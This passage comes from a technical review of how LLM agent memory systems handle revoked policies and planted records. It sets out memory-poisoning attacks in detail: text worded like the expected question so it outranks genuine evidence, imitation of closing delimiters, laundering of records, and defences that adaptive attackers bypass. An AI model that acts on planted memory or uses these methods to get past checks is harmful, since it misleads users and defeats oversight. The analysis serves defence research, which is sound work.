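The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. With direct loading, they wrote both records in the system's own format. With indirect loading, they supplied plain text that described the change and left the system to revoke the old policy itself. Revocation failed in three ways:

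1. The system never recorded it. Given plain text, cognee, langmem and Mem0 stored both policies but marked the old one as revoked in none of the nine scenarios.
2. The system recorded it but hid it. Zep marked the old policy in six scenarios but doesn't show the mark to the application, which therefore can't filter on it.
3. The system recorded it and showed it, but returned the record anyway. Graphiti does this by default, and Mem0 does it if a developer changes one setting.

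With direct loading, Graphiti and the altered Mem0 returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it first, above its replacement. Shen and colleagues attribute the ranking to the old rules' more absolute wording, such as "must be blocked" rather than "monitored". They wrote the nine pairs of policies themselves, so real policies could rank differently.

The other systems did better with direct loading. cognee and langmem deleted the old record, and Mem0 withheld it by default. The paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is therefore too broad, although it holds for changes described in plain text, which is how most users would announce them.

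The table shows how often the models chose the unsafe action on the two systems that returned marked records, in percent.

| Defence | Graphiti | Mem0, setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| Check on the chosen action | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| Filter that removes revoked records before the model reads them | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same filter plus the instruction | 0.0 | 0.0 |
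| The guard that Shen and colleagues designed | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The instruction helped little because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was out of date. The check on actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a deployed check wouldn't have. On Mem0, the default filter accounts for the whole difference. With it on, the same stored data led to no unsafe choices in 810 trials.

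More capable models weren't consistently safer. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. It varied much more between scenarios. In the three policy scenarios where the system prompt had no relevant safety rule, models chose the unsafe action 86.7% of the time. In the five scenarios with a rule forbidding the action, they chose it 12.9% of the time, mostly in one scenario about deleting backups. The two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much a rule in the prompt helps.

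*TRAP* (2026) reports a similar result for old tool results that an attacker replays to an agent. Explicitly signalling that an authorisation had been revoked reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Three checks at the gateway to the tools eliminated them in the cases tested. One blocked the old result before it reached the agent. The other two, a single-use ticket and a version number for the state of the environment, let the result through but rejected the invalid action that followed.

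### Why better provenance would not have helped

The revoked policies pass provenance checks because the organisation wrote them, and more careful provenance tracking would only confirm this. TMA-NM, for example, would label such a policy as trusted and allow the agent to act on it. If the system also ranked trusted records higher, the revoked policy would become more prominent. A designer can avoid this by treating the origin label as an upper limit on what a record may authorise, and by letting a record that fails the freshness check authorise nothing. This requires dependable revocation, which *Clawed and Dangerous* lists among the weak points of the 50 papers it reviewed.

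### Where the guard works and where it fails

Shen and colleagues propose a two-stage guard that sits between the agent and any memory system. The first stage drops every record that the system has marked as revoked. The second looks for contradictory pairs among the remaining records and withholds the older record in each pair.

The guard treats two records as being on the same subject if they share at least 45% of the content words in the shorter record. It treats them as contradictory if they contain opposite terms, different numbers or unequal counts of negations. If the timestamps don't show which record is older, the guard keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version used the order of the search results instead. On a store without metadata, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

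The zeros in the table come from the first stage, which reads the same mark as the ordinary filter. The second stage has to work without marks, so indirect loading is the real test of it, and there the results were mixed:

- On Mem0's two configurations, there were no unsafe choices in 810 trials each, compared with 5 and 24 when only the store's own filter was on.
- On Zep, unsafe choices fell only from 364 to 315 of 810. Zep splits one policy into several records and revokes some of them, and the guard caught 4 of 14.
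- On cognee and Graphiti, the guard did slightly worse than no defence (53 unsafe choices against 44, and 83 against 81) because it also acted on contradictions that had nothing to do with the revocation.

Across all systems, the guard withheld 22 of 132 current facts under indirect loading, or one in six. The guard also has nothing to compare when a revocation has no replacement. If the manager tells her assistant that the rule on uninsured parcels no longer applies, and the memory store neither marks the rule as revoked nor saves her statement, the assistant keeps applying the rule.

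Neither the guard nor a filter can undo what the agent has already learned from a revoked record. Suppose the assistant sends an uninsured parcel under the old rule and records the decision. That note is new and unrevoked, so the assistant may rely on it for the next shipment. When Shen and colleagues saved an unsafe decision as an explicit record in Graphiti, later agents chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs on the next task, even with the filter on, and in 83.1% two tasks later. When the decision went through Graphiti's normal processing, which discarded most such notes, the rates were 7.5% to 12.8%. An agent that carefully logs its own decisions is therefore more exposed. Preventing this would require a record to lapse when the record it relied on is revoked.

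A second agent that searches the same store isn't an independent check. After a first agent made an unsafe choice, a reviewing agent with its own question made the same choice in 96.3% of cases. Filtering every agent's reads reduced this to zero.

In the last experiment, the agents had imitation tools and used a dangerous one in 17.2% of runs without a defence and in 2.2% with the filter. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands didn't change this rate, because the old policy led to actions that the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous.

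### How a summary loses an expiry date

A freshness check can't enforce an expiry date that is missing from the record. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from writing to repair, illustrates this with a supplier's onboarding document. An attacker has inserted a payment procedure valid only until June 30. On May 30, the agent reviews the document and saves the payment details as a supplier preference, without the date. On July 13, it processes an invoice and pays into an obsolete account.

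Even without an attacker, a genuine temporary arrangement would become a standing rule in the same way, and the stored text would read like any other preference. The example is illustrative and doesn't show how often summaries drop dates. In the benchmark's classification, Chen and colleagues define a temporal validity failure as the use of expired or outdated information as if it were current.

Preserving the date in the summary's wording helps only if the model later compares it with today's date. A safer design extracts dates before summarising and stores them as metadata that the model can't drop. A summary of several sources could then take the earliest expiry date among them, much as it takes the lowest trust label. A permanent fact summarised with a one-week arrangement would expire within a week, so it is better to keep temporary and lasting facts in separate records.

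Many facts have no stated end date, so a memory system has to estimate one. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, uses a rule that such a system could borrow. If the text gives a duration, a model calculates the end date from it. If the condition is temporary, such as an urgent deadline, the model uses common sense to set a limit. If the fact is roughly permanent, such as a move to a new city, the model sets a date far in the future. Models can misjudge how long facts stay true. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a test of memory designs over long periods, the system sorted 161 facts by how quickly they change and put only 120 (75%) in the expected class.

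### Whether age protects against planted records

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested whether a planted record loses its effect as the agent has other conversations and saves other notes. It placed 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 sessions between the planting and the request that activates the record. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 51–61% of the time across the whole range. With TMA-NM, none succeeded, because its labels don't change with time.

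Waiting alone therefore gave no protection in this test. But a real assistant may go through eight sessions in one busy day, and the test varied the number of sessions, not an expiry time or a decay rate. MemSecBench doesn't test the effect of decay either, because its OpenClaw configuration has decay switched off.

An expiry time limits how often a planted record can affect the agent's actions. If the manager sends two parcels a week, the note about Alder could affect about 104 bookings in a year without an expiry time, and about nine with a 30-day expiry. The first booking would still go wrong if it fell within those 30 days, and a single wrong payment could do serious harm if it were large.

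This limit disappears if the agent's own activity renews the record. Lin and colleagues point out that systems which keep recent or frequently used records may retain hostile entries and discard legitimate ones. They also describe an attack called Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renew the planted text. An expiry time should therefore run from when the original text arrived, copies and summaries should inherit it, and reading a record should not extend it.

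### When the newest record is the false one

Replacement creates the opposite hazard, because a planted record is usually newer than the true one. Suppose the manager recorded last year that the firm's approved carrier is Birch Freight, and the courier page then leads the assistant to save Alder as the approved carrier. Both records have the same subject and relation, so a rule that removes outdated facts by always preferring the newer value would retire Birch and leave Alder as the only approved carrier in active memory.

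The MemStrata rule that Yadav describes compares subjects, relations and values, but not sources, so a newer false record could displace an older true one. His tests wouldn't reveal this problem because the newer value was always correct. The second stage of the guard from Shen and colleagues has the same problem, because it withholds the older of two contradictory records whenever it can date them. These are inferences from how the rules work, and neither study measured how often a false record displaces a true one.

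Benign text can cause the same error. In *Ground Truth First*, a system filed a user's permanent allergy under current health, where a note about a passing cold replaced it. *All-Mem* (2026) reports that treating an additional detail as a replacement is a common harmful mistake in its updates. It limits the damage by archiving the old record and linking to it from the new one, so the system can recover it.

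*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) proposes that rumours and an assistant's invented statements shouldn't overwrite memory, and that a fact confirmed many times should be harder to replace than one stated once. The first proposal amounts to a provenance check on updates. The second is safe only if the system ignores repetition by untrusted sources, as TMA-NM does.

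A workable rule combines the two kinds of check by letting a new record replace an old one only if the new record's origin is at least as trusted. The courier page then couldn't replace what the manager said, but she could change it herself at any time. The same restriction should apply to revocation. Otherwise, a web page could cancel a safety policy just by containing a statement that the policy no longer applies. The software should also date records by its own clock, because a page can give any effective date. These restrictions delay some true updates. If Birch announces a new telephone number on its website, the assistant has to keep using the old one from the manager until she confirms the change.

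### The costs of expiry, re-confirmation and deletion

Short expiry times are easy to enforce, but they remove facts that are still true. An assistant with 500 lasting facts and a 90-day limit would lose or have to renew about 2,000 records a year. Short limits make sense for permissions, payment details and temporary arrangements, where acting on an outdated record is harmful, while preferences such as morning collections can be kept longer.

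Re-confirmation keeps the true facts but takes up the user's time. In the same example, the assistant would ask more than five questions a day. It can ask fewer if it waits until it is about to use an old record for something important. It should also say where the record came from. "Is Alder still your approved carrier?" is easy to answer yes to without checking, whereas "A web page you asked me to read in March said that Alder is your approved carrier. Is that right?" gives her a reason to check.

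Hard deletion gives the strongest protection against a missing filter, since a store can't return what it no longer has, but it also removes history that an auditor might need. In *Ground Truth First*, every design that discarded the original events after summarising them could no longer answer questions about the past. A design that marked old records as replaced and kept the earlier value in the new record's text correctly answered 120 of 123 questions about changed facts.

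Deletion can also remove much more than the user intended. Lin and colleagues report results for LinEra, a system that deletes a source together with everything derived from it. When the model had summarised whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

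## Ranking retrieved memories by trust

Some systems keep untrusted records available but rank them lower when the agent searches its memory. A system can withhold a revoked rule without losing anything it needs, but withholding every untrusted record could remove a web page that may be the agent's only source for a courier's telephone number. Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi tested, ranks untrusted records lower by default, and his measurements show that it is hard to decide by how much.

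### Why text phrased like the question wins

Similarity search puts the record that most resembles the request first, even if that record is false. Suppose the manager asks which courier her firm has approved for parcels. Last year, in a message mostly about invoices, she mentioned that they would be going with Birch from now on. A planted record stating that "the courier our firm has approved for parcels is Alder" repeats the words of her question and contains little else, so it will probably be closer to the question in embedding space than her message is.

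*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) measured part of this effect. It compared a sentence containing the evidence for an answer with the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. Retrieval models scored the lone sentence higher, probably because one embedding has to represent the whole text, so the unrelated parts dilute the relevant one. An attacker can leave out the unrelated text that fills real conversations.

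In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrieval models and found that they favour passages naming an answer the model already rates as likely, even when the passage states the wrong relation. For example, a question about where a company is headquartered could retrieve a passage that mentions the expected city only as the founder's birthplace.

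*TrustRAG* (2025), a defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, assumes an attacker who optimises text for similarity to the expected question. Karunanidhi's attack needed no optimisation, because his false statements simply reused each question's wording. This made their cosine similarity to the question 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. With the trust ranking switched off, a false statement ranked first for all 120 questions.

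### The Aegis score and its margin

Aegis first fetches more records than it needs, then re-orders them by a weighted sum:

score(m) = w_s·sim(q, m) + w_t·τ(m) + w_e·e(m) + w_d·d(m) + w_p·p(m)

Here sim(q, m) is the cosine similarity between the request q and the record m. The number τ(m) represents the record's trust level and is 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal, 0.85 for privileged and 1.0 for system. The last three terms cover how useful the record has been, its age and its provenance metadata.

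If the last three terms are equal, an untrusted record u outranks a trusted record t when

w_s·sim(q, u) + w_t·τ(u) > w_s·sim(q, t) + w_t·τ(t).

Moving the similarities to one side gives

sim(q, u) − sim(q, t) > w_t·(τ(t) − τ(u)) / w_s.

The right-hand side is the margin, the extra similarity an untrusted record needs to overcome its lower trust. In Karunanidhi's experiment the genuine conversation counted as internal, so the trust gap was 0.7. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted statements' gain of 0.32 exceeds that margin. Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.544.

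The next table scores four invented records, again ignoring the last three terms. The first two are ranked against each other when the manager asks about her approved courier, and the other two when she asks for Birch's telephone number.

| Record | Trust value | Similarity | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's remark that the firm uses Birch | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
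| Planted statement that the firm approved Alder | 0 | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Birch's number, copied from its website | 0 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
| Manager's note about the office printer | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With the default weights, the planted statement ranks above the manager's remark. The raised weights reverse that order, but also rank a note about a printer above the telephone number she asked for.

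The raised weights penalise an untrusted record by 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, while perfect similarity adds only 0.45. A trusted record with a similarity of 0.46 therefore scores 0.452, more than any untrusted record can. Karunanidhi concludes that the trust term has become a hard exclusion filter. But untrusted records are excluded completely only when enough trusted records score this high to fill every place in the results, which is likely in a large store where most records concern the same person or firm.

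### What the weights did on LongMemEval

Karunanidhi stored the chat history for each of the 120 questions as roughly 250 records. The planted statements, three per question or 1.2% of the memory, were labeled untrusted, and everything else was labeled internal. For each question, Aegis retrieved 15 records, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those alone or say that they didn't contain the answer. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

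| Memory and weights | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved records | Questions with a planted record ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, trust weighting off | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, raised weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights gained two correct answers out of 120, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. They moved a genuine record into first place for 13% of questions, so the planted statements' advantage must vary between questions. But the planted share stayed at 20%, or three records out of 15, and the model reads all 15, so changing their order makes little difference unless it pushes a record out of the results. Karunanidhi admits that he chose the shipped weight by intuition and that a default feature of his product had no measurable effect on the attack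 it was meant to stop.

Raising the weights produced 21 more correct answers, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015), but accuracy was still far below that of the clean memory. On average, between one and two planted statements per question remained in the results, so for at least some questions, too few trusted records scored highly enough to fill all 15 places.

### When honest records are untrusted

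In this test, only the false statements were untrusted, so the trust label identified the attack perfectly. In practice, untrusted channels also carry harmless text. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to see how much this matters.

For Corpus M, Karunanidhi relabelled as untrusted a fifth of the records that held no evidence for the answers, then added the same false statements. About 94% of the untrusted records were therefore harmless. The raised weights still lifted accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, so their benefit doesn't depend on a label that marks only malicious text. However, because none of the harmless untrusted records held evidence for the answers, suppressing them removed distractions along with the false statements. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper bound on the benefit.

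In corpus N, the records with the true answers carried the untrusted label, and no record contained a false statement. With trust weighting off, the model answered 103 of the 120 questions correctly, an accuracy of 0.858. With the raised weights, it answered five correctly, an accuracy of 0.0417, and no record containing an answer reached it for any question.

The model answered "I don't know" 96.2% of the time. That is safer than a confident false answer, but an attacker could make an agent forget genuine information just by getting it stored through an untrusted channel. A cautious developer who labels a reliable data source as untrusted would cause the same loss by accident.

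Corpus N is a deliberate worst case, since few agents get all their useful information from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent with untrusted evidence for 10% of its questions would lose about 10% of its answers. He doesn't know the proportion in real systems. Running both corpora with and without the raised weights cost $11.22 in model fees, so a developer with a similar ranking formula could afford to measure the loss in their own system.

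The raised weights may even suppress harmless untrusted records more than planted ones. The harmless records disappeared from the results in both corpora, whereas planted statements still held 8.8% of the places in the first experiment. These figures come from different memories, but the formula predicts the pattern. It applies the same penalty to every untrusted record, and a planted record that copies the question's wording starts with a higher similarity score than a harmless one that mentions the answer in passing, so it is more likely to stay in the results.

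Karunanidhi argues that no weight can both push the planted statements below the genuine evidence and let honest untrusted records rank well. To push the planted statements down, the margin must exceed 0.32. An honest untrusted record then ranks below every trusted record that is up to 0.32 less similar to the question, and a store about one person may contain many of those. The argument is plausible for his data, but he tested no weight between the two settings and used only one embedding model. Another model might spread the similarities further apart and leave more room for a compromise.

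Multiplying trust factors doesn't obviously solve the problem either. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, computes a record's trust as a product of factors such as the reliability of its source and of the agent that wrote it. Trust drops further for each kind of problematic material (untrusted, sensitive or revoked) among the record's ancestors. A record with several such ancestors can end up with almost no trust, however relevant it is. Permissions are one of the factors, but MAP-Graph also enforces them separately by removing records the agent isn't allowed to use before it ranks the rest, so high similarity can't get those records retrieved.

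### A cap on untrusted records

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a limit on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted records. Planted records couldn't exceed this limit, however similar they were to the question. Harmless untrusted records would still keep some places, because the system would reserve places for untrusted records instead of lowering their scores. He says he has neither built nor tested this.

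His data suggest that the size of the cap would matter a great deal. The planted statements took three of 15 places, so a 20% cap would have let all three through. A cap of one place would have kept two of them out. But that place would go to the untrusted record most similar to the question, which is likely to be a planted one if an attacker anticipated the question. The model would then read one false statement alongside any trusted evidence, and nobody has measured how often it would still be misled.

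A tight cap on untrusted records is also a disadvantage when those records contain the correct information. In Corpus N with trust weighting off, untrusted records filled about half of the 15 places. One place might be enough for a telephone number but not for an answer that combines several conversations. Filling the remaining places with barely relevant trusted records could also do harm. When Karunanidhi retrieved 30 or 50 records instead of 15, accuracy on questions that span several sessions fell from 0.742 to 0.677 and 0.613, respectively. A capped system should probably leave some places empty.

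Zep, which sells a memory system, argues that filtering after a search is weaker than filtering before it, because excluded records still fill the candidate list. A cap on untrusted records would have the same weakness if applied after the search, since an attacker could plant enough records to fill the list and leave no trusted candidates for the other places. Searching trusted and untrusted records separately would avoid this. A cap also depends on correct labels, so it would not limit laundered records, which would count as trusted.

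As of late 2026, there seems to be no published test of such a cap. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of how poisoned experience shapes an agent's memories, doesn't provide one, because its fabricated records carry no visible provenance labels.

The closest tested alternative is *SAFE-Mem* (2026), which decides whether to retrieve a record based on how the agent will use it. It stores a claim as a description of what its source said, for example that a courier page called Alder the approved carrier. The agent can retrieve this record to tell the manager what the page said, but not to make a booking. The system stored the planted memory in 38.0% of attacks on GPT-5.6-terra and 57.6% on GPT-4o-mini. The memory reached the context for the attacker's target request in 1.1% and 2.8% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 55.7% without a defence.

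The attacks achieved their final goal in 2.6% and 6.2% of cases. These rates are higher than the retrieval rates, so some successes probably had another cause, such as an error by the judge. Repeating the planted text helped the attacker little against SAFE-Mem. With five paraphrased copies, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded at most 7.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% against A-MemGuard, which looks for consensus among memories. Unlike a cap, SAFE-Mem has to classify what each request needs as well as where each record came from.

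### Trust scores that fade with time

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also ranks memories by trust, but it bases that trust on a record's content instead of the channel the record came through. The paper's agent answers questions about hospital patients, and all staff share its memory. As in MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who plants records that redirect one patient's identifier to another's.

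Before the agent saves a record, a guard model gives it a trust score from 0 to 1, based on whether the generated code is safe and relevant and whether the answer matches the known correct one. Further checks look for suspicious wording and can re-run the code in an isolated environment. When the agent searches its memory, the system lowers each record's score according to its age, drops records that score below a threshold or contain known attack phrases, and ranks the rest by similarity and trust combined. Sunil and colleagues don't give the decay rate or the ranking weights, so the margin can't be calculated as it can for Aegis.

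They ran 101 attack queries with each of two models, using the same model as agent and guard. With GPT-4o-mini, 23 candidate records reached the memory check. All scored 0.4 or less, and the system rejected every one, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 candidates reached the check. The system rejected 69, which averaged 0.35, and stored the other 82, which all scored a perfect 1.0. Of the 82 stored records, 54 were malicious.

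In Sunil and colleagues' two runs, no record scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any trust threshold in that range would have given the same results. This gives little support to their conclusion that the threshold needs careful calibration. The problem was the scores, since Gemini's confidence was as high for the attacks as for the genuine queries. The scoring could even use the dataset's correct answers, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

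The experiments did not really test ranking or decay. The GPT-4o-mini run left no records to rank. For the Gemini run, Sunil and colleagues only simulated retrieval, and their threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82 records. They had hoped that decay would make the memory heal itself as planted records aged. But records that start with a trust score of 1.0 and decay at the same rate fall below the threshold at the same age, whether or not they are malicious. A newly planted record would even outrank an older genuine one that was equally similar to the query.

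Their attack experiments are more informative about ranking. When the memory was empty, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time. Adding six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, cut this to about 7%, because the agent often retrieved them instead of planted records. This protection weakened as the agent retrieved more records. When it retrieved ten, attacks succeeded 38% of the time. Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison.

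That doesn't follow for an attacker who can predict the question. Karunanidhi's planted statements ranked first for every question, even among some 250 genuine records. Sunil and colleagues tested one pair of patients and one target question, and ranked records by counting the single-character edits that separate two texts. The planted records contained a second patient number and a redirection, which made them less similar to the question than the genuine records.

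A model asked to judge trust during retrieval can also withhold harmless memories when there is no attack. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge each of the ten retrieved memories separately and drop any that seemed untrustworthy. The model saw neither the user's question nor the memory's source conversation. It dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions, although none of the memories was malicious. In a blind audit of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that gave a reason to drop them. Accuracy didn't measurably fall (the change was +0.6 percentage points, 95% CI −2.6 to +3.8), so an operator who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice the missing memories.

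## Whether unscanned memory can be treated as inert data

Any large memory store will hold some unscanned text and some malicious text that a scan has missed. Ranking by trust keeps only part of this text away from the model. Some designers argue that the rest does no harm as long as the software handles memory as data and never as instructions. Inert data is text that a system can store or pass on without the text influencing what the system does. Whether a record is inert depends on where its text is.

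### Four places where the text can be

The note about Alder is inert while it sits unretrieved in a database, provided the storage software handles the text only as a string of characters. That condition fails if a program pastes the note into a database command, or if an administrator's web page displays it in a way that lets the browser run it as a script. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares planted memories with malicious scripts that a website stores and later serves to its visitors, because both stay in storage until something loads them.

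Once the system indexes a note for search, the note can affect the results even if the model never reads it. A planted note can crowd out trusted records in the ranking or cause replacement rules to retire a true one. An indexed note is inert only in the sense that it can't give the model a command, and only if the index is built from embeddings or keywords. Building a knowledge graph or a summary usually requires a language model to read the text and write something new.

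Unscanned memory cannot be treated as inert data once it is loaded into a model's context window, because the model computes its output from everything in the window. A stored note can therefore change the output whether or not it contains a command. The model may disregard the note, but nothing in how it works guarantees this.

The system can also give the model that plans the agent's actions only a name for the text, such as note_17, and have the surrounding software pass the text to a tool. The text then can't change the plan unless it reaches the planning model some other way, such as in an error message that quotes it. It can still do harm after it is passed to the tool. If note_17 contains a false account number, the payment goes to the wrong account. If the software emails the note to a colleague whose own assistant reads the message, the text enters that assistant's context window.

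Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, define two kinds of read that capture this difference. In an opaque read, a local program processes a file and returns only a bounded result, such as an error code or a hash. In an exposed read, the file's contents, or an open-ended description of them, reach a model or another component that can decide what happens next. The danger requires three events in order:

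W^τ(f, t_w) ≺ R^↑(f, t_r) ≺ A^H(t_a)

In a memory attack, an agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file, an exposed read of that file follows, and a high-risk action comes after that. While the text is only stored, just the write has happened. A file that loads automatically is a special case, because writing to it in effect schedules the exposed read.

### Marking memory as non-executable

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that marks text retrieved from memory as non-executable data. The term comes from computer hardware, where a processor will not run any instruction stored in a region of memory marked non-executable, whatever the instruction contains. If a language model could likewise be prevented from following instructions in marked text, nobody would have to scan memory for commands.

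Zou and colleagues write that marked text "cannot be interpreted as instructions", but they don't explain what would stop a model from interpreting it that way. A processor enforces the mark in its circuits, whereas a language model receives it as more text or a few extra tokens, so the protection depends on the model treating the marked text as data. That is hard to reconcile with the first design principle of AgentKernel, which puts security checks outside the model's context because a successful injection could defeat a check inside it.

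In addition to using a non-executable mark, AgentKernel labels incoming text with one of five trust levels, then applies pattern rules, a language model classifier and a detector for attacks that develop over several turns. Separate software limits which files and servers each tool can reach. The design includes a good deal of scanning, so it gives little support to skipping it. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could blur the boundary between trusted and untrusted passages so that the system trusts a memory too much. They have not yet tested the system under attack, so there is no success rate for the mark.

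Delimiters are a simpler form of the same idea. The software puts retrieved records between markers and tells the model that everything between them is reference material. If the markers are fixed, an attacker can imitate the closing one so that the text after it appears to be outside the record. Developers can prevent this by choosing random markers or removing imitations from the record. The markers then show accurately where the record ends, but the model can still act on its contents. In the MPBench tests, many planted records got into memory even though the payloads for email, chat and web tasks arrived in a block labelled as untrusted.

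Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. She makes this point about an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train models to separate instructions from data. With structured queries, the software sends the developer's instructions and the outside text through separate channels, and the developer trains the model to obey only the instruction channel. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over text that a tool returns. Both methods can make a model less likely to obey a planted command, and they are the strongest argument for placing unscanned text in the context.

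Memory complicates this ranking because agent programs put it in different places. Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 files or similar stores that could carry planted text into the model's context. Text from 26 of these entered through the user's turn, and text from the other five entered through the system prompt. Models complied more often with planted text in the user's turn. Zha and Wang suggest that the training contributes to this by teaching models to treat the user's turn as a direct request. They report the compliance rates only as "high" and "lower", so the size of the difference is unknown.

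Giving memory the lowest rank, alongside web pages and tool output, would weaken the instructions people store there for the agent to follow. If the manager tells her assistant never to send a parcel uninsured, the assistant should still follow that rule next month, but at the lowest rank the rule would have no more authority than an ordinary web page. Giving all memory the user's rank would avoid this, but a planted rule would then have her authority too. The software has to know where each record came from before it can choose a rank, so it still needs a reliable origin label.

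Training also can't guarantee that a model will resist an attack nobody tried during development. Gadgil and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers who adapted their methods to each defence bypassed them at rates above 90%. The study covered several kinds of defence, not only instruction-ranking.

### Storing typed entries in place of free text

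A memory system can leave less room for commands by refusing to store free text. Zha and Wang propose keeping new notes in a candidate store that the agent never loads automatically. The software promotes a candidate c to trusted memory only if it passes every part of a rule:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

A candidate memory entry must match a permitted format, come from an allowed source and apply to an allowed area. Its authority must not exceed A_max, and its lifetime must not exceed T_max. The model can propose entries but can't approve them. When the agent loads trusted memory, the software displays only a fixed set of fields and leaves out the original wording.

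The assistant could then store "collection time: morning", with the user as its source and an expiry date, but not a paragraph from a courier's website. If the collection time has only three permitted values, an attacker who controls the field can only choose one of those three, and the developer can test what the agent does with each. Adding a comments field would remove this protection, because the field could hold a command.

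A typed entry can still be false. "Approved courier: Alder" fits the format, so if it came from a web page, only the source condition can reject it. Requiring typed entries also excludes some memories that users want. Zha and Wang's schema rejects free-form instructions about the future, so it would reject a harmless request to pack glass in two boxes. They accept this loss of expressiveness for the sake of safety.

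In their evaluation, the complete defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated and didn't disrupt normal work. They applied it to one of the three frameworks and didn't report success rates or delays. The promotion step also checked candidates for injection patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how well typed entries work without scanning.

### Keeping the planner away from the text

The strongest case for leaving memory unscanned comes from designs that keep planted text away from the model that chooses the actions, so the model doesn't have to resist it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several such designs. In one, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. In another, it fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent opens any outside material.

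CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, develops this into a full system. If the manager asks her assistant to book the courier in her notes for a parcel to a customer, it works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads her request and writes a short program. The program finds the relevant note, extracts the courier's name, looks up the customer's address and makes the booking.
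2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step requires someone to understand the note, a separate model with no access to tools reads it and returns a value, here the name of a courier.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

A command in the note can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote all of it without reading the note. But the note can make the reading model return "Alder" as the courier's name. If the policy doesn't restrict where that name may come from, the assistant books Alder without departing from the plan.

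Control flow is the sequence of tools that the agent uses, and values are the details it gives them, such as a recipient or an amount. Let u be the trusted material that the planner reads, and let m be the untrusted text in memory. If T(u, m) is the sequence of tools, the design protects control flow when

T(u, m) = T(u, m′) for every m and m′.

In other words, changing the untrusted text never changes which tools the agent uses. Let X(u, m) be the values that matter for security. The design protects them when X(u, m) = X(u, m′) as well. A system can meet the condition on tools but violate the one on values, as in the Alder booking.

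Even control flow is only partly protected if the plan contains a choice. The planner might write, "If the note describes the parcel as fragile, use the specialist courier." Planted text can then select a branch, but only one that the planner wrote. If the manager asks her assistant to do whatever a customer's email requires, the planner can't list the steps in advance because they depend on the email's contents. The designer then has to restrict the task, involve the manager or give up some of the protection.

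Persistent memory is harder to isolate than web pages and emails because a planner often needs it to make a good plan. For example, the planner should know that the manager wants insured parcels. But if the program loads all her notes into the planner's context, the planner sees any poisoned note before planning begins, and the split gives no protection. The program can safely load only records with a trusted origin. It has to keep the rest behind references or send them to a model without tools.

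### Why text in the context keeps its influence

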